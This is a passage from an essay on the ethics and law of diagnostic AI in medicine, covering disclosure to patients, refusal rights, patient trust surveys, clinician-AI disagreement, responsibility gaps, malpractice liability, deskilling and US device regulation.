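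The point about responsibility is right. A signature on a form doesn't make a bad sepsis alert safer, and the patient is the person least able to judge it. But hospitals don't always do what Hatherley asks of them. Heat maps, one of the suggested safeguards, did not help clinicians correct for biased models in Jabbour's experiment. The main wrong is using a poorly tested system, but keeping quiet about it also prevents patients from protecting themselves. The comparison with doctors' biases has a similar weakness. Everyone knows that doctors have prejudices, and a patient who suspects one can see another doctor, but she can't avoid software she has never heard of.

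Hatherley quotes Frank Ursin and colleagues, who say that failing to disclose AI "may amount to a form of deceit". Whether it does depends on what patients assume. Three-quarters of UK radiology departments use AI, so it is less reasonable for a patient to believe that a radiologist read her scan unaided than it would be if hardly any hospitals used it, though many patients probably still believe this. *Materiality and practicality*, a reply to Hatherley, agrees that disclosure shouldn't be mandatory, "at least not in an upfront fashion", but disputes parts of Hatherley's argument.

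Michelle Mello, Danton Char and Sonnet Xu proposed a middle position in 2025, in which the duty to inform depends on how much harm the tool could do and what the patient could do with the information. In *Machine learning applications in healthcare and the role of informed consent*, Lorenzini, Shaw and colleagues also look for an answer that varies with the situation, and argue that ethical and practical considerations need not conflict.

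This is the most useful of the three approaches because it spares patients notices about tools that hardly affect them. But it has a loophole: the hospital largely controls what a patient can do, so it could make the information useless to her by offering no alternative, then cite that as a reason not to tell her. A better test is what she could do with the information if the hospital gave her reasonable options.

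### A sorting tool and a drafting tool

Suppose a hospital uses software to sort head scans. It moves scans that may show bleeding to the top of the radiologist's list, and the radiologist reads all of them in the end. The same hospital has a language model that reads a doctor's notes and drafts a diagnosis, which the doctor edits and signs. Applied to these tools, the three positions give roughly the following answers:

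| | Software that sorts scans | Language model that drafts the diagnosis |
|---|---|---|
| Cohen, on US law in 2020 | Probably no liability for silence | Probably none, but the case is stronger if the patient asks or the doctor mostly accepts the draft |
| Hatherley | No duty to tell patients, but the hospital must make sure the sorting is safe | No duty to tell patients, but doctors shouldn't use unreliable drafts |
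| Mello, Char and Xu | Some risk, but little that a patient can do, so a general notice is probably enough | More risk and more that a patient can do, so the doctor should tell her |

The sorting tool can harm patients even if a radiologist reads every scan. If 80 scans are waiting and the radiologist reads ten an hour, a patient whose bleed the software misses could wait eight hours while others overtake her. Knowing about the software wouldn't help her much. She needs the hospital to check how often the software leaves a serious scan near the bottom of the queue, and a notice on the hospital's website can tell anyone interested that it makes these checks.

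A patient who knows about the draft can check the notes for errors, mention a symptom the doctor left out, and ask what the doctor thought before reading the draft. This matters because language models often adopt a suggestion in the text they are given and then present the symptoms as evidence for it.

The more of the judgment software supplies, the stronger the doctor's reason to tell the patient. A doctor who only asks a chatbot about a drug's side effects doesn't need to announce it, just as she wouldn't announce opening a textbook. Some intermediate cases will be hard, such as when a doctor asks for a differential diagnosis and finds nothing on it that she hadn't considered.

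### Can patients share a decision that nobody can explain?

Jens Christian Bjerring and Jacob Busch argued in 2021 that opaque AI undermines shared decision-making, in which the doctor contributes medical knowledge and the patient contributes her values and preferences. If AI becomes more accurate than doctors, doctors will have to rely on it. If it is also opaque, they can't tell the patient why it reached its conclusion, so she has to decide without information that a shared decision requires.

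One reply is that patients rarely learn how a doctor reached a diagnosis either. When a pathologist finds cancer in a biopsy, the patient doesn't hear which features of the cells led to that conclusion, and probably couldn't judge them if she did. She asks what the result means for her and what she can do about it.

Bjerring and Busch's supporters can answer that the pathologist has reasons even if the patient never hears them. A second pathologist can look at the same cells and disagree about something specific. This difference is important, but it counts against opaque AI only when nobody can check the result another way, and a second pathologist can still examine a slide on which software has found cancer.

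The objection is stronger when software predicts something that no doctor can see. Suppose a network examines a heart tracing that looks normal and gives a patient a 20% chance of developing an irregular heartbeat. If the network is well calibrated for people like her, she can weigh that 20% against the side effects of a preventive drug, which is a large part of what she needs to share the decision. But if she asks whether her years of marathon running might make the figure wrong, her doctor may have no idea. (Whether a recommendation weighs benefits and harms as the patient would is a separate problem, about values.)

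Bjerring and Busch are right that something can be lost, but in most diagnoses a doctor has other evidence to discuss with the patient. If she has none, she should say so, because the patient can also use a statement like "the program puts your risk at 20%, and I can't check it."

### What does a patient need in order to object?

Thomas Ploug and Søren Holm (not the Holm who distinguished the Validation View from the Explanation View) start from what a patient would need to challenge a diagnosis. They call this "contestable" AI diagnostics. In their view, patients need information of four kinds, which they break down into 13 specific requirements. Take a woman whose skin software has labelled a mole as probably harmless:

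| Kind of information | What she might ask | What she could object to |
|---|---|---|
| Use of data | What did it know about me? | It had only the photograph, and her mother had melanoma |
| Bias | Does it work as well on dark skin? | The test included very few patients with skin like hers |
| Performance | How many melanomas does it miss? | It misses one in ten, and she would rather have a biopsy |
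| Division of labour | Did the dermatologist examine the mole? | A nurse took the photograph and nobody has looked since |

She can raise all these objections without knowing how the network works. Contestability is therefore easier to achieve than full explainability, and it lets the patient act on what she learns.

It still takes work. Somebody has to collect the information, much of which makers don't publish, and the hospital has to keep records. If the mole turns out a year later to be a melanoma, the woman will want to know what the software's result was and what the dermatologist thought before seeing that result.

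Being able to contest a diagnosis also helps confident patients most. Patients who would never question a doctor won't question the doctor's software either, so hospitals can't treat a lack of complaints as evidence that a system works.

### Could patients refuse AI altogether?

Ploug and Holm also proposed a right to refuse AI in diagnosis and treatment planning. Hatherley distinguishes two versions. The weak version lets patients refuse a diagnosis made entirely by software, and the strong version also lets them refuse a doctor's use of AI as an aid.

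The weak version already has applications. In 2018 the FDA allowed the sale of IDx-DR, which checks photographs of the eye for diabetic retinopathy in primary care clinics and tells the patient either to see a specialist or to come back in 12 months. No clinician has to interpret the photographs. A patient who refuses could ask for a specialist instead, but if the nearest one is 100 miles away, she may go without an eye test.

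Ploug and Holm give three grounds for a right to refuse AI diagnosis: doctors help patients work out what they want, AI can be biased and opaque, and patients may have rational concerns about what AI will do to society. A concern counts as rational if the patient can explain how society could end up in a bad state, and the explanation is consistent and compatible with the scientific evidence. For example, a patient might fear that a few companies will monopolise diagnosis.

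Hatherley objects that the third ground would allow patients to refuse far too much. People have long had rational concerns about managed care, in which US insurers control costs partly by limiting which doctors and treatments they pay for. If rational concerns gave patients a right to refuse, they could refuse managed care too. The objection works against the third ground, and one patient's refusal wouldn't do much about monopolies. But the objection doesn't apply to a patient who refuses for a good medical reason, such as that nobody has tested the system on people like her.

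A more serious objection is that patients who refuse AI may get worse care. That doesn't justify denying them the right to refuse, because competent adults may refuse even life-saving treatment. But the doctor must tell them how the alternative compares. A woman who is told only that "AI will help to read your scan" doesn't know whether refusing is safer or more dangerous. Based on Sweden's MASAI trial, her doctor could tell her that AI-supported screening finds more cancers, but that nobody yet knows how many of the extra cancers would have caused harm.

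Refusing AI is also different from refusing an operation, because somebody else has to do the work. If standard screening takes two readings per woman, the 44% reduction in MASAI leaves about 1.12, so each woman who refuses adds 0.88 of a reading. Suppose 100,000 women are due for screening:

| Share who refuse AI | Extra readings | Increase in radiologists' reading work |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 4,400 | 4% |
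| 30% | 26,400 | 24% |
| 60% | 52,800 | 47% |

A screening programme could easily accommodate the first group. Accommodating the third would make other women wait longer, unless the programme hired more radiologists. If women refuse, it would be fair to ask them to wait until a radiologist is available, but not to make them wait as a punishment.

Refusing some tools has almost no effect. A patient can ask the hospital not to run the software that prioritises head scans on hers, but it will still move other people's scans ahead of hers. And as hospitals reorganise around AI, they may no longer have enough staff to offer an alternative. A right to refuse therefore makes most sense for software that decides alone or largely determines the diagnosis, as long as a reasonable alternative exists.

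### What do patients say they want?

The Pew Research Center surveyed 3,488 US adults in June 2026, and 72% said it was extremely or very important that healthcare providers tell them if AI is being used in their care (Kikuchi, 2026, *Americans want transparency when AI is used in their healthcare*). Nearly half didn't know whether anyone had used AI in their care (Mukherjee, 2026, *Most Americans want providers to disclose AI use*), and 53% felt they had little or no control over its use (Gleeson, 2026, *53% of US adults feel they have no say*).

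Whether Americans are comfortable with AI in their health care depends heavily on the question. In *Americans want human oversight of AI in health care, Pew survey finds* (2026), 60% said they would be uncomfortable if their provider relied on AI for diagnosis and treatment, 30% said they would be comfortable, and 10% were unsure. But in a Gallup survey, over half were comfortable with AI making such decisions if a clinician could review and override them, according to *Patient comfort with AI’s clinical decisions tied to provider oversight* (Vaidya, 2026). Only 36% of primary care clinicians thought their patients were comfortable, an underestimate of 20 percentage points, according to *Patients Trust AI More Than Doctors Expect* (Yesil, 2026).

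Different samples may explain part of the gap between the Pew and Gallup results, but the mention of a clinician who can overrule the AI probably explains much of it. A leaflet that says "a doctor always checks the result" would therefore reassure many patients, but it would mislead them if the doctor usually just agrees with the AI.

Many people haven't made up their minds. In a Stanford-led survey, only about a quarter of US adults were comfortable with providers using AI, but nearly a third were neutral, and 44% were neutral about doctors using it for second opinions. Handler, Nair and colleagues (2026), in *Your doctor may already be using AI*, also found that 36.6% of people who had used AI for their own health had a lot or a great deal of trust in it to interpret lab results or scans, compared with 10.4% of other people. Using AI may have increased their trust, or people who already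 trusted it may have been more willing to try it.

Focus groups give a better idea of people's reasons. *Patients’ Perspectives on the Implementation of AI in Radiological Diagnostics* (Karger, 2026) reports on seven focus groups with 34 patients, held in Germany between November 2022 and June 2023. Participants imagined that their doctor suspected multiple sclerosis and wanted an MRI scan. One called AI "just the tin idiot that evaluates data". All but three would choose a radiology practice that used AI, provided that the radiologist remained responsible for the diagnosis. Participants wanted the radiologist to form an independent opinion, not merely check that the AI's answer was plausible.

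All the participants wanted openness about the use of AI, and thought they should know what data it was trained on and how accurate it was. Roughly half didn't mind a black box if it demonstrably performed better, while the other half wanted someone to be able to reconstruct how the system reached a diagnosis. Philosophers are divided in much the same way.

Karger then asked what they would do if an AI-supported report suggested a serious disease. Only one person would simply trust it and accept treatment. If their doctor doubted the AI, most would want another opinion, almost always from a person. The groups were well educated and liked technology, and they met when chatbots were new, so their views may not represent German patients in 2026. But their fear that doctors would approve results without checking them properly has held up well.

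Not every patient wants to know whether their doctor used AI. In *Patients’ and Physicians’ Perceptions of AI Integration in Prostate Cancer Diagnosis*, one patient compared his doctor to a plumber and said, "It's his tool, he doesn't need to tell me". Another wanted to know when AI had influenced the doctor's opinion. Doctors can satisfy both by mentioning the software in a sentence and offering to say more.

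### How do people react to disclosure?

Experiments with the public suggest that openness about AI often reduces trust, at least when people don't know the doctor. Many doctors expect it to build trust, and those interviewed for *Physician Perspectives on the Impact of Artificial Intelligence on the Therapeutic Relationship*, a study of mental health care, called it key to their relationship with patients.

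In *Public Perception of Physicians Who Use Artificial Intelligence*, 1,276 adults rated a fictitious doctor. Some read that the doctor used AI for administration, diagnosis or treatment, and the others read nothing about AI.

| What people read | Competence | Trustworthiness | Empathy | Willingness to make an appointment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing about AI | 3.85 | 3.88 | 4.00 | 3.61 |
| AI for administration | 3.71 | 3.66 | 3.80 | 3.32 |
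| AI for diagnosis | 3.66 | 3.62 | 3.82 | 3.16 |
| AI for treatment | 3.58 | 3.61 | 3.72 | 3.15 |

Every kind of AI lowered every rating, and the differences between the kinds weren't statistically significant. People rated the doctor lower even for using AI on paperwork, which suggests that they were reacting to the word "AI" more than to the risk of a wrong diagnosis.

Reis, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Influence of physician and consumer demographics on AI-use penalties in primary care*, found the same pattern with 1,030 US adults. Participants saw advertisements for family doctors who either used AI tools for diagnosis and therapy or never did. They rated the AI users as less warm and less competent, and were less willing to book an appointment with them or follow their treatment plans. The effect on booking was about half a standard deviation. If you picked one person at random from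 each group, the one who saw the AI user would be less willing to book about 65% of the time, compared with 50% if AI use had no effect.

The penalty was larger among people under 45, although Reis and colleagues hadn't planned that comparison. The penalty hardly depended on the doctor's age, sex or race.

Part of this penalty may arise because the other doctors' statement, "we never use AI", made them more attractive. The earlier experiment didn't have this problem and still found a penalty. But both experiments asked people to judge doctors they had never met from a few lines of text. Cardiology patients in *Patient information needs for transparent and trustworthy cardiovascular artificial intelligence* mostly said that AI wouldn't change their opinion of their own doctor, and some said they would think more highly of a doctor who kept up with technology. People can be wrong about how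 they would react, but it is plausible that being told about AI matters less to patients who have seen the same doctor for years.

Doctors who disclose that they used AI may also have to say whether it agreed with them. *AI disagreement may shake patient trust in doctors* (Tutella, 2026) describes an experiment led by researchers at Penn State. In it, 135 US adults had a short online therapy session with "Dr. Alex", a chatbot playing a human doctor, who recommended cognitive behavioural therapy and offered a second opinion from an AI assistant. Participants found the recommendation more credible when the assistant agreed. When it disagreed, they saw more medical uncertainty and thought the doctor lazier. Both effects appeared only among people who found Dr. Alex humanlike.

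This is weak evidence about real doctors, since all the participants were talking to a chatbot about everyday stress. But some loss of confidence after a disagreement is reasonable. In the earlier example, a clinician is right 75% of the time and an AI 85% of the time, and their mistakes are independent. Over 10,000 yes-or-no cases, they would agree on 6,750, and the clinician would be right in 6,375 of those, or 94%. They would disagree on the other 3,250, and the clinician would be right in only 1,125, or 35%. A patient who learned of the disagreement and stayed just as confident in her doctor would be making a mistake. Thinking the doctor lazy is harder to justify, and S. Shyam Sundar, one of the researchers, suggests that doctors can counter that impression by explaining why the AI might have disagreed.

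### If disclosure lowers trust, should doctors keep quiet?

A serious argument against telling patients that AI was used is that disclosure may make them less likely to follow their doctor's advice. Suppose AI raises the number of correct diagnoses from 80 to 85 in every 100 patients, and 90% of patients follow their doctor's advice. Without AI, 72 patients get the right diagnosis and act on it. With undisclosed AI, 76.5 do. But if disclosure makes only 80% follow the advice, the number falls to 68, fewer than without AI. In this example, disclosure cancels the whole benefit if it lowers the share who follow advice by more than about five percentage points.

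Nobody knows whether disclosure has such a large effect in practice. The experiments measured what people said they would do after reading about an invented doctor, not whether patients took their tablets. They also compared doctors who disclosed using AI with doctors who didn't use it or didn't mention it. A hospital that already uses AI needs to compare patients who hear about it from their doctor with patients who find out later from a newspaper or a lawyer. The second group could easily lose more trust, including trust in their doctor or the hospital.

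Even if silence did preserve trust, that trust would depend on patients not knowing something that most of them say is very important. The survey results that give hospitals a motive to say nothing are also evidence that the information is material. If many patients would hesitate on learning that software had largely determined their diagnosis, their doctor has more reason to tell them.

Patients' wishes alone can't settle what a doctor must disclose. Some patients would trust a doctor less if they knew her religion, but she has no duty to tell them. Her religion doesn't affect whether the diagnosis is right, whereas diagnostic software may affect it a great deal. By the same reasoning, she needn't mention the program that schedules her appointments, even though people in the experiment rated doctors lower for using administrative AI.

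Supporters of disclosure often promise too much. An article on DataEthics.eu, *Do patients need to know when AI is part of their treatment*, quotes the Danish National Center for Ethics as saying that disclosure protects patients against harm, promotes autonomy and increases trust. Protection and autonomy are plausible benefits if patients can act on what they learn, but current evidence makes the increase in trust doubtful. A hospital that adopts disclosure to become more popular may drop it when its ratings fall.

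A better reason to worry about falling trust is that the distrust may be unwarranted. A patient who hears only "we use AI" can't tell whether to be reassured or alarmed, so she relies on what she already thinks of AI. The remedy is to tell her more. A doctor could say, "The software thought this mole was harmless. I'd examined it first and I agree, but it misses about one melanoma in ten, so come back if the mole changes." That takes about ten seconds and gives her the doctor's own opinion, the software's error rate and what to do next.

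## What should a clinician do when the AI disagrees, and who answers for errors?

A radiologist reads a screening mammogram and sees nothing wrong. Software with a better record than hers marks a small area as probable cancer, but nobody can say what it responded to. She looks at the area again, still sees nothing, and has to decide whether to call the patient back for more tests.

### What the better record tells her

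The software can have a better record than the radiologist and still probably be wrong about this woman. Suppose it catches 90% of cancers and the radiologist catches 80%. Each raises a false alarm for 10% of healthy women, and they make their mistakes independently. If 100 of 10,000 women have cancer, the results are:

| | Women | Women with cancer | Share with cancer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both flag the mammogram | 171 | 72 | 42% |
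| Only the software flags it | 909 | 18 | 2% |
| Only the radiologist flags it | 899 | 8 | 0.9% |
| Neither flags it | 8,021 | 2 | 0.02% |

When only the software flags a woman's mammogram, the radiologist is right 98% of the time. But women in this group are about 80 times as likely to have cancer as those whom neither flags, and they include 18 of the 20 women whose cancers the radiologist missed. The radiologist can therefore believe that a woman in this group is probably healthy and still have a good reason to order an ultrasound.

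The 2% figure depends heavily on how often the software raises false alarms. If it flagged only 2% of healthy women, about 9% of the women it alone flagged would have cancer. Radiologists can't work out from the software's overall accuracy how often it is right when they disagree with it, so their hospital should tell them.

### Giving ground or holding firm

Philosophers call two people epistemic peers if they have the same evidence and are equally good at judging it. Suppose two friends who are equally good at arithmetic divide a restaurant bill in their heads and get different answers. On the equal weight view, each should take the other's answer as seriously as their own and become much less confident. On the steadfast view, a friend who did the sum correctly may stick to her answer.

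Kempt and Nagel's *Responsibility, second opinions and peer-disagreement* (2021) applies the equal weight view to doctors. If a colleague had flagged the mammogram, the radiologist couldn't just ignore her, but the two could discuss it. The colleague might point out a slight distortion in the tissue, and the radiologist might reply that it is a scar from an old operation. One of them would often change her mind.

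Thomas Grote and Philipp Berens describe a dermatologist and an opaque algorithm that reach different diagnoses with similar confidence, an example that Pozzi, Sand and Jongsma (2026) discuss in *The Ethics and Epistemology of Clinician-AI Disagreement in Medicine*. Without knowing how the algorithm reached its diagnosis, the dermatologist can't tell how much weight to give it. Grote and Berens say that deferring would seem reasonable, because the algorithm has probably learned from several experts, but they think its opacity leaves her without proper grounds for doing so.

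Kempt and Nagel conclude that an AI system can't be a peer, because it doesn't offer reasons or respond to them. A radiologist can't confirm the software's flag if she accepts it, or explain what the software got wrong if she rejects it.

Even if the software is opaque, the radiologist can compare the marked area with the woman's earlier mammograms. If they show an old scar there, she has information the software may lack, and a good reason to keep her own reading. If she simply sees nothing, her reason is much weaker, because a radiologist who misses a cancer also sees nothing.

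Pozzi and colleagues give an example in which the doctor has information that the software lacks. A 75-year-old with a history of bleeding in the gut has a small blood clot in the lung. An imaginary system recommends a full dose of blood thinners, while an experienced clinician, Dr Parker, would rather monitor the patient closely. She can see that the patient is stable, and the patient has told her about bad experiences with these drugs.

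Overruling the AI can also be dangerous when it is right. Pozzi and colleagues mention the 2015 accident on the Smiler rollercoaster at Alton Towers, in which five people were seriously injured after someone overruled a computerised safety system. They know of little documentation of similar cases in medicine, but such cases would be hard to spot, because when a doctor ignores a correct warning, the hospital may record only a missed diagnosis.

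### A second human opinion

Kempt and Nagel propose a "rule of disagreement", under which a doctor must consult a second doctor if the AI's diagnosis contradicts hers, but needs to do nothing more if it matches. A person always makes the final decision, and the two doctors can discuss their reasons.

They defend the rule with an analogy. A doctor asks a colleague with an excellent record for a second opinion. The colleague disagrees but dies before they can discuss it. Kempt and Nagel say the doctor shouldn't just adopt the dead colleague's diagnosis, since the colleague can no longer take responsibility for it. That seems right, but it would be reckless to ignore the diagnosis. A sensible doctor would order a test to find out whether her colleague was right, and she could do that without consulting anyone else.

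Whether the rule saves or adds work depends on how many radiologists would otherwise read each mammogram. In the example, the software and the radiologist disagree about 1,808 of 10,000 women, so the rule saves 8,192 readings if the alternative is two radiologists and adds 1,808 if it is one.

Kempt and Nagel accept that the rule gives up some of AI's advantages. A doctor still has to make the first diagnosis, so the software saves less time and does little for places with too few experts. They make an exception to the rule where there are no doctors at all. In a blog post, *Meeting the challenges of using automated second opinions* (2021), they anticipate that doctors may look at the AI's answer first and make their own diagnosis fit it. One remedy is software that shows its result only after the doctor has recorded a diagnosis.

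A more basic problem is that the second doctor may have the same weaknesses as the first. Lang, Nyholm and Blumenthal-Barby make this objection in *Responsibility Gaps and Black Box Healthcare AI* (2023), and expect it to become more serious as AI improves. A second radiologist who catches 80% of cancers overall would probably find fewer than 14 of the 18 that only the software flagged, because cancers that one radiologist has already missed are likely to be harder to see than most. If two people can always overrule the software, patients lose the benefit of its finding cancers that people can't see. An ultrasound may be a better way to settle the disagreement, since it provides new evidence instead of another reading of the same image.

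Jongsma and Sand (2022) object in *Agree to disagree* that agreement also needs to be justified. A doctor and an AI may reach the same answer for different reasons, or by coincidence, and both may be wrong. They argue that if disagreement requires a second human opinion, agreement does too, and AI would then make diagnosis slower than before.

This goes too far, because in the example, asking for another opinion on all 8,021 women whom neither the radiologist nor the software flags would find at most two cancers. That figure assumes that the radiologist and the software make mistakes independently. If the software missed half of the cancers that the radiologist missed, instead of a tenth, there would be ten cancers in this group. A hospital can look for shared mistakes whenever doctors diagnose a cancer between screenings, by checking whether both the radiologist and the software had cleared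 the last mammogram.

Pozzi and colleagues reject a single procedure for all disagreements. In Dr Parker's case, a second opinion could delay urgent treatment, and the second doctor might recommend a third option. They suggest that Dr Parker could learn from the disagreement and choose a short course of blood thinners. This usefully shows that she doesn't have to choose between the AI's recommendation and her own, but a compromise isn't automatically safer. A short course could expose the patient to bleeding without treating the clot properly.

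Their conclusion also gives hospitals little to train staff on. No procedure will suit every disagreement, but a hospital can write one for a particular tool and task. For the flagged mammogram, the procedure might let the radiologist dismiss the mark if she can record a specific harmless cause, such as a scar that hasn't changed for years. If she can't, it might require another test or a second reader.

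### The responsibility gap

Lang and colleagues describe a radiologist who does defer to the AI. He suspects that a tumour is malignant, but a more accurate AI system is highly confident that it is benign. He has disagreed with it before and been wrong, so he doesn't recommend a biopsy. The tumour is malignant, and the patient dies because of the delay.

People are usually responsible for an outcome only if they knew enough about what they were doing and had enough control over it. The radiologist couldn't check how the software reached its answer. The developer had never heard of the patient, and the software can't be responsible for anything. In 2004 Andreas Matthias called this kind of situation a "responsibility gap".

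Some philosophers deny that there is a responsibility gap. Some say that if the software meets an accepted medical standard, nobody did anything wrong, even though a patient died. Lang and colleagues reply that this assumes the standard is morally good enough. Others, such as Ezio Di Nucci, say that whoever hands over a task stays responsible for the result. But the radiologist also weighed his own judgment against the software's better record, and Lang and colleagues think it strange to give him all the blame merely because the software can't take any.

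They divide the gap into four and propose that the people involved voluntarily share it:

| Gap | What nobody seems able to do | Who should take responsibility |
|---|---|---|
| Anticipatory | Foresee which patients the software will get wrong | Programmers and their company |
| Explanatory | Tell the patient why the software reached its result | The hospital and its clinicians |
| Retrospective accountability | Answer for harm that has already happened | The hospital and its clinicians |
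| Corrective | Prevent the same error from happening again | Programmers and their company |

The radiologist would tell the patient that he had relied on the software and that this had caused grave harm, and he would apologise. The hospital would help with the costs, even if it didn't regard the error as malpractice. The company would study the error and use it to improve the system.

The proposal gives each job to people who can do at least part of it. Developers can look for patterns in a system's errors even if they can't explain individual errors, as researchers did when they found that COVID-19 detectors relied on shortcuts. A bereaved family would at least hear from someone who didn't blame the error on the computer.

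But all this is voluntary, which is a weakness. Lang and colleagues say that refusing to take responsibility would be wrong but not blameworthy. A company that wants to avoid the expense could accept that description and still refuse. An apology may also lead to a lawsuit. Lang and colleagues respond that better diagnoses should mean fewer errors overall, but that is little help to a radiologist who is sued after apologizing.

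They may also be asking for too little. They point out that companies and hospitals knowingly choose systems that will sometimes make mistakes nobody can explain. If so, paying for the harm looks like an ordinary duty rather than generosity. The patient is the only person who may not have agreed to the risk. Giubilini makes a related point in *It is not about AI, it is about humans*, that we can learn from talk of responsibility gaps about obligations health professionals already had before AI.

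Clinicians seem more willing than philosophers to blame the doctor. Those interviewed for *Should Physicians Take the Rap?* (Lang, Kostick-Quenet and Smith, 2025) disagreed about whether responsibility gaps exist, but agreed that physicians are responsible when they use black-box tools. It wasn't always clear whether they thought this was fair or only inevitable.

### Whom do jurors blame?

Radiologists have good reason to worry about lawsuits. AuntMinnie's *Malpractice suits tied to diagnostic errors, rising costs* describes an analysis of nearly 400,000 malpractice cases over 30 years. Diagnostic errors featured in 71.3% of radiology claims, compared with 27.6% in other specialties, and payments in radiology cases since 2010 averaged $344,197.

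In *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?*, Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer (2020) asked 2,000 US adults, as potential jurors, to judge a doctor who received AI advice on a drug dose. The advice was either standard or unusual, the doctor either followed or rejected it, and the patient was harmed. According to Health Imaging's *Radiologists who follow AI-based recommendations may be safer from malpractice liability*, doctors who followed standard advice were less likely to be held liable than those who rejected it. But doctors who rejected unusual advice and gave the standard dose had no similar protection.

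This is only indirect evidence about the mammogram, because it concerns treatment. Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) describes a closer match. Michael Bernstein and colleagues asked more than 1,300 people to judge a radiologist who had missed either bleeding in the brain or an abnormality in the chest. These are the results for the brain bleed:

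| What participants read | Share who sided with the patient |
|---|---|
| Nothing about AI | 56% |
| The AI missed the bleed too | 50% |
| The AI missed it too, and participants learned how often it wrongly clears a scan | About 33% |
| The AI found the bleed | Nearly 75% |

Some extra blame is reasonable when the AI found the bleed, because the radiologist had a warning and could have looked again. But jurors hear only about the warnings that turned out to be correct. In the mammogram example, the radiologist disagrees with 909 flags and is right about 891. None of those 891 women will sue her for missing a cancer, so a jury will see only cases from the other 18. Bernstein thinks people often assume AI gets everything right. Telling jurors how often the software raises false alarms would help them judge whether the radiologist acted sensibly.

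The way a radiologist uses AI may also affect how much she is blamed for an error. In a 2026 follow-up, *Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice*, Bernstein and colleagues asked 282 people about a radiologist who missed something that the AI had flagged. Nearly 75% thought she had failed in her duty of care when she had read the scan once, compared with 53% when she had read it twice, although the mistake and the harm to the patient were the same. According to AJMC (2026), nobody yet knows whether a second reading would reduce blame when the AI also misses the problem.

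These participants read a short description, whereas real jurors listen to expert witnesses and argue with each other. Tobia also said, in a statement quoted by DOTmed, that many such cases would never reach a jury.

### Following or ignoring AI for the wrong reasons

If doctors expect to be judged this way, they have reasons to follow the AI regardless of whether it is right. The radiologist might call back all 909 women to protect herself, although 891 of them are healthy. Worse, if she suspects cancer and the software doesn't flag it, she may decide not to investigate, reasoning that a jury will be more lenient if the software was wrong too.

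The law can also lead doctors to ignore AI. AuntMinnie's *4 steps for physicians to influence AI legal issues* reports legal scholars' argument that doctors are legally safest if they follow the usual standard of care and use AI only to confirm what they would have done anyway. But AI can't improve a doctor's decisions unless it sometimes changes them. Tobia and colleagues' results suggest that jurors may be more open to unusual AI advice than these scholars fear, but a cautious doctor probably still won't risk following it.

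A hospital needs a record of the software's warnings so it can find out when its doctors should defer to them. It may be tempted not to keep one, since a correct warning that someone ignored would look terrible in court, but that would put the hospital's protection ahead of the patient's interests.

Second readings are a better response, as long as the radiologist examines the scan carefully both times. AuntMinnie's *Can AI reduce malpractice risk for radiologists?* says they may take longer but could, in theory, reduce automation bias. But a radiologist who glances at a scan for two seconds so that the record shows two readings gets the legal protection without helping the patient. A hospital could discourage this by checking how often second readings change a diagnosis and whether the changes are correct.

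### Does the clinician stay able to disagree?

All these safeguards depend on the radiologist still being able to find cancers by herself. Kempt and Nagel expect her to keep this skill under their rule, because she would still make the first diagnosis. Doctors who always work with AI may get less practice.

*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) looked for this effect at four centres in Poland. In a colonoscopy, a doctor examines the bowel with a camera, partly to find adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. The centres started using AI to detect polyps in late 2021, but doctors still did some colonoscopies without it. The study compared the colonoscopies done without AI before and after that change.

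After the centres introduced AI, doctors working without it found at least one adenoma in 22.4% of patients, down from 28.4% before. HMP Global Learning Network gives a plausible range of 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points for the drop. Adjusted for patients' age and sex, the odds of finding an adenoma were 31% lower. If the patients in the two periods were otherwise alike, doctors working without AI would miss adenomas in about 60 more of every 1,000 patients than before.

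A commentary quoted in the journal's media release on Scimex calls this the first real-world clinical evidence of deskilling, which may be too strong. The study was observational, and something else may have changed at the centres over the same months, such as the doctors' workload or the mix of patients. The study ran only from September 2021 to March 2022, according to Reiss, in *AI use in colonoscopies may erode doctors' tumor detection skills, study finds*, and experienced doctors seem unlikely to lose a skill so quickly. They may instead have paid less attention when the AI was off. Budzyń and colleagues also suggest an effect on doctors' behaviour. The result is the same for the patient, but poor attention may be easier to fix than lost skill.

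Later evidence is more encouraging. *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, an editorial about a study by Okumura and colleagues, calls that study "a reassuring signal" for colonoscopy with AI. A doctor can learn from seeing what the software marks, or she can lose skill if she stops searching and relies on the software to search for her. Which happens may depend on how she uses it. AI for colonoscopy marks polyps during the examination, so she has little chance to form her own opinion first. A radiologist can practice forming her own opinion on every scan if she records her reading before she sees the software's.

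Suppose the radiologist's skill faded and her sensitivity fell from 80% to 64%, a drop of a fifth, much like the one in Poland. In 10,000 women, the cancers that only the software flagged would rise from 18 to 32, and those that both missed from two to about four. She would be wrong more often when she overruled the software, and a colleague giving a second opinion might have lost the same skill.

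To check whether radiologists are losing their skills, hospitals can regularly give them old scans with known diagnoses to read without AI. If their results get worse, they need more practice, and the hospital should stop counting their approval as an independent check. It would also be unfair to blame a radiologist alone for missing the software's mistakes if her hospital had let her lose the ability to catch them.

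## What transparency does the law require?

A radiologist in Texas who uses AI software to read a mammogram has to tell the patient about it. EU law doesn't require a radiologist in Germany using the same software to do so, and this won't change when the EU's AI Act applies in full. However, from 2028 the maker will generally have to give hospitals in Germany detailed information about the software's accuracy and limits.

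These laws require different kinds of transparency from different people. Most concern system transparency or disclosure, and very few entitle anyone to an explanation of a single result.

### Which software escapes device regulation?

In the United States, software intended for diagnosing disease is normally a medical device, and its maker usually needs the FDA's permission to sell it. In 2016 Congress exempted some clinical decision support in the 21st Century Cures Act. To escape device regulation, software must meet four criteria:

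1. It doesn't acquire, process or analyse a medical image, a signal from a laboratory test, or a pattern or signal from equipment such as a heart monitor.
2. Its purpose is to display, analyse or print medical information, such as a patient's symptoms or a clinical guideline.
3. It supports health care professionals, or gives them recommendations, about prevention, diagnosis or treatment.
4. It is meant to let the professional independently review the basis for each recommendation, so that she doesn't rely primarily on the software when deciding about a patient.

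The FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), issued on January 29, sets out how the agency interprets these criteria. The guidance isn't binding, and companies can meet the statute's requirements in other ways.

Under the first criterion, software that analyses images remains a device however well it explains its output. This includes software that marks abnormalities on a mammogram, measures a nodule or labels a mole as benign. Software that uses only the radiologist's written report can qualify for the exemption, because the report counts as medical information. The FDA also treats a single blood glucose result as medical information, but it treats the stream of readings from a continuous monitor as a pattern.

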